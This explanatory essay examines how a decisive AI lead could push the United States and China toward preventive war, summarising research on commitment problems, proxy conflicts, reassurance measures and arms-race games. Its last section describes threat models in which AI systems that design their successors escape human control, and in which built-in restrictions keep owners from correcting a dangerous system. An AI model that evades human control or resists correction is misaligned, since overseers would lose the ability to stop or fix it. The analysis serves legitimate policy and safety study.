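A dominant state with a very large lead in AI would have a motive to rewrite rules it had written itself. It might not need to fight, because it could offer its best models and chips only to countries that accepted its terms, or set technical standards that others had to follow.

Rivals have already seen arguments for using a lead this way. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991," the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal. Amodei meant this to protect democracy, but a Chinese or Russian official could reasonably read it as a plan to subordinate their country permanently.

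The leader would find it easiest to impose terms on countries that depended on its technology. Nuclear-armed states could refuse more of those terms. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but Fearon notes that it has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

Domestic politics might restrain the leading state, but a decisive lead in AI could remove that restraint. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled a system that gave such a lead would have as great an advantage over people at home as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A coup could bring a smaller coalition to power with different foreign aims. Other governments would therefore have to consider who might control the system in a few years, as well as what the state's present leaders intended.

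### Taiwan and other third parties

Taiwan, which China claims and the United States helps to arm, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A war there could begin for reasons unrelated to AI and become a war over AI. Mueller points out that in such a war China or the United States might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. Fearon adds that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, though the United States could protect them better by dispersing and moving them.

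Smaller states may also take risks because they expect a patron to protect them, as Corinth did when its quarrel helped bring Sparta into war with Athens. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) multiplies four factors to model this route to a great-power war: the rate of smaller conflicts, the share that draw in great powers on opposite sides, the share of those that escalate, and the share of escalations that leaders fail to defuse.

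Suppose ten smaller conflicts begin each year, great powers join opposite sides in 10 per cent of them, and 20 per cent of those escalate. If leaders defuse 95 per cent of the escalations, the result is

10 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01,

or one great-power war in a century. If they defuse only 90 per cent, there are two. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the final step.

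Kempkey and her co-authors think AI could weaken that step in particular. Autonomous weapons leave less time for decisions and make it harder for a patron to deny involvement or restrain a client, and fake videos and messages can make crisis communication harder to trust. No proxy war during the Cold War led to direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and her co-authors attribute this to constant crisis management, which sometimes barely succeeded and was helped by direct communication and having hours to decide. Better crisis-management technology could offset some of the danger. They do not estimate how likely a great-power war is overall, so their model cannot be used to judge whether a third party is a more probable cause than a direct confrontation over AI.

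### Could the leader promise restraint?

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made it strong enough to do so. They are not sure such an advantage is possible, but they think the fear of one could alone cause a preventive war.

They give two reasons why a promise would be hard to believe. The gains from breaking it could grow enormously with American power, making today's penalties look trivial. American aims could also change if new leaders took office or the existing ones became more ambitious. The table shows four kinds of measure they consider.

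| Measure | Example | Weakness if the United States really could dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Promises backed by reputation | A pledge to respect sovereignty, with a larger role for Congress in decisions about war | A damaged reputation may matter little to a state that no longer needs partners |
| Costs paid regardless of later behaviour | Heavy spending on ways to make AI follow published rules | An aggressive government would pay them too, to avoid an early attack |
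| Deposits that it would forfeit | AI chips kept in another country and used remotely | It might take them back by force |
| Built-in limits | Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack | Rivals would have to verify the limits and rule out hidden weapons without them |

Patell and Guest also present a formal model in which one state knows whether it is aggressive, and its rival must decide whether to attack without knowing this. In the basic version, a promise can keep the peace only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as what an aggressive leader would gain from domination. In the bargaining example, a dominant state with a 0.90 chance of winning could take the remaining 0.30 of the benefits in every period, because the rising state could expect nothing from a war. At a discount factor of 0.95, this gain is worth 6.0, or six times everything at stake in a single period.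 The penalty would have to be at least that large, which is far more than the usual diplomatic penalty for breaking a promise.

The rival is easier to reassure if it is unsure whether the United States will gain the ability to dominate it. Suppose it thinks domination would be ten times as bad as a preventive war. If it is certain that the United States will gain that ability, it will attack unless it puts the chance of misuse below 10 per cent. If it sees only a 30 per cent chance of that happening, it can accept a chance of misuse of up to a third. Patell and Guest consider this uncertainty more realistic than certainty. A rival that expected to catch up would need reassurance only until it did.

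Pledges and diplomacy could reduce the danger without solving the commitment problem. Deposits and built-in limits come closer to solving it, but they depend partly on technology that does not exist and on a government willing to give up some control over its own forces. Patell and Guest also warn that new restrictions on AI weapons could lead rivals to think such weapons were near, increasing the fear the restrictions were meant to reduce.

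Britain's concessions to the United States around 1900 show that a binding promise is not always necessary. However, a decisive American lead in AI could endanger China itself, a risk Britain did not face when it made those concessions.

### Shared rules and a slower pace

Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China would both prefer that neither raced to superintelligence. They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with a game in which each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that wants the most points should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

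An archived RAND newsletter reports on a study that found the race could instead become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. The disagreement is largely about the value of winning alone. Katzke and Futerman set that payoff at 2, but their game would become a prisoner's dilemma if it were greater than 10. They set it low because they think even the winner would face a serious risk of war, loss of control or a coup. A government that dismissed those dangers would see far more to gain from racing.

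Even two governments that wanted to hold back would need to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and that inspections have worked for weapons that are similarly distinct. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think civilian and military AI are so closely connected that inspectors would need access to both countries' military and economic secrets. Smaller training runs are easier to hide, which supports Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism about inspections.

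Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. This could make rules about weapons enforceable. It would do less to solve the commitment problem, because a state could still gain a large advantage from civilian AI that made its economy and research more productive.

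American and Chinese leaders have discussed the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons at several summits, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This promise is easier to believe than one to give up an advantage, because each government has its own reasons to comply. But the agreement does not limit how far either country can get ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule, because automated launch decisions might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Dead Hand.

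American policy in late 2026 leaves little room for an agreement to slow down. In September, President Donald Trump said that whoever wins in AI wins, and that the United States would stay ahead of China. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and recommend that the United States work on safety both alone and with others. If Pachocki's proposed measure helped American companies agree on safety limits, the American lead might grow more slowly, but the agreement would not bind Chinese companies or either country's government.

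Slower AI progress could ease the commitment problem, because the side gaining power would have more time to compensate the side losing it. In the example, the rising state's chance of winning drops from 0.55 to 0.10 in one step. If it fell in eight equal steps, and the dominant state gave up the entire stake in the meantime, waiting would be worth 9.4 to the rising state, slightly more than the 9.0 it could expect from war. With five steps, waiting would be worth 7.6, and the rising state would still attack. If each step takes a year, delaying progress by a few months would not be nearly enough.

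No government would make concessions that large. But if each side's cost of war were 0.15 instead of 0.10, five steps would be enough, and the losses from a nuclear war would be far greater than that. Pacing could therefore work alongside nuclear deterrence even if it could not keep the peace by itself. Both countries would have to slow down, though. If only the United States did, Chinese leaders would have less to fear, but American leaders would again worry about losing their lead.

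### When neither state gains

If the United States and China destroyed each other's data centres, the countries that stayed out would have a larger share of the world's remaining computing power. Macedon gained in a similar way after the Greek cities exhausted themselves, but a likely winner is harder to name now. Most other countries rely on American or Chinese models, and on chips from Taiwan that a war could cut off, so they might improve their relative position and still end up poorer.

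A state could also lose control of the AI it built to win the race. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI systems that design their successors without human involvement. They think a government that ran this process at full speed would probably lose control of it, and that victory could go "not to any state, but to the AIs themselves." Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely a state is to lose control, but they argue that the likelihood is higher if superintelligence would give its builder a decisive military advantage. To gain that advantage, a state would have to improve its AI much faster than its rivals, leaving little time to develop controls. An AI system that could defeat every army would also be extremely dangerous if nobody controlled it.

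A government might understand this and go ahead anyway. Katzke and Futerman imagine that American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. If they hold back, they see a 20 per cent chance that China will build it and either dominate the United States or lose control. Leaders who considered these outcomes equally bad would choose to build. If both governments built it, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control, there would be a 19 per cent chance that at least one lost control. By comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

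A shared danger could also give the two governments a reason to cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. But both governments would have to take the danger seriously, and even one that did might still race if it feared the other would not stop.

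Measures that reassure a rival could also make AI harder to control. Patell and Guest consider designing AI systems that refuse to help attack another country and that build successors with the same restriction. To convince a rival, the restriction would have to survive attempts by the systems' owners to remove it. But the same protection could prevent the owners from changing a system's goals if it began to behave dangerously.
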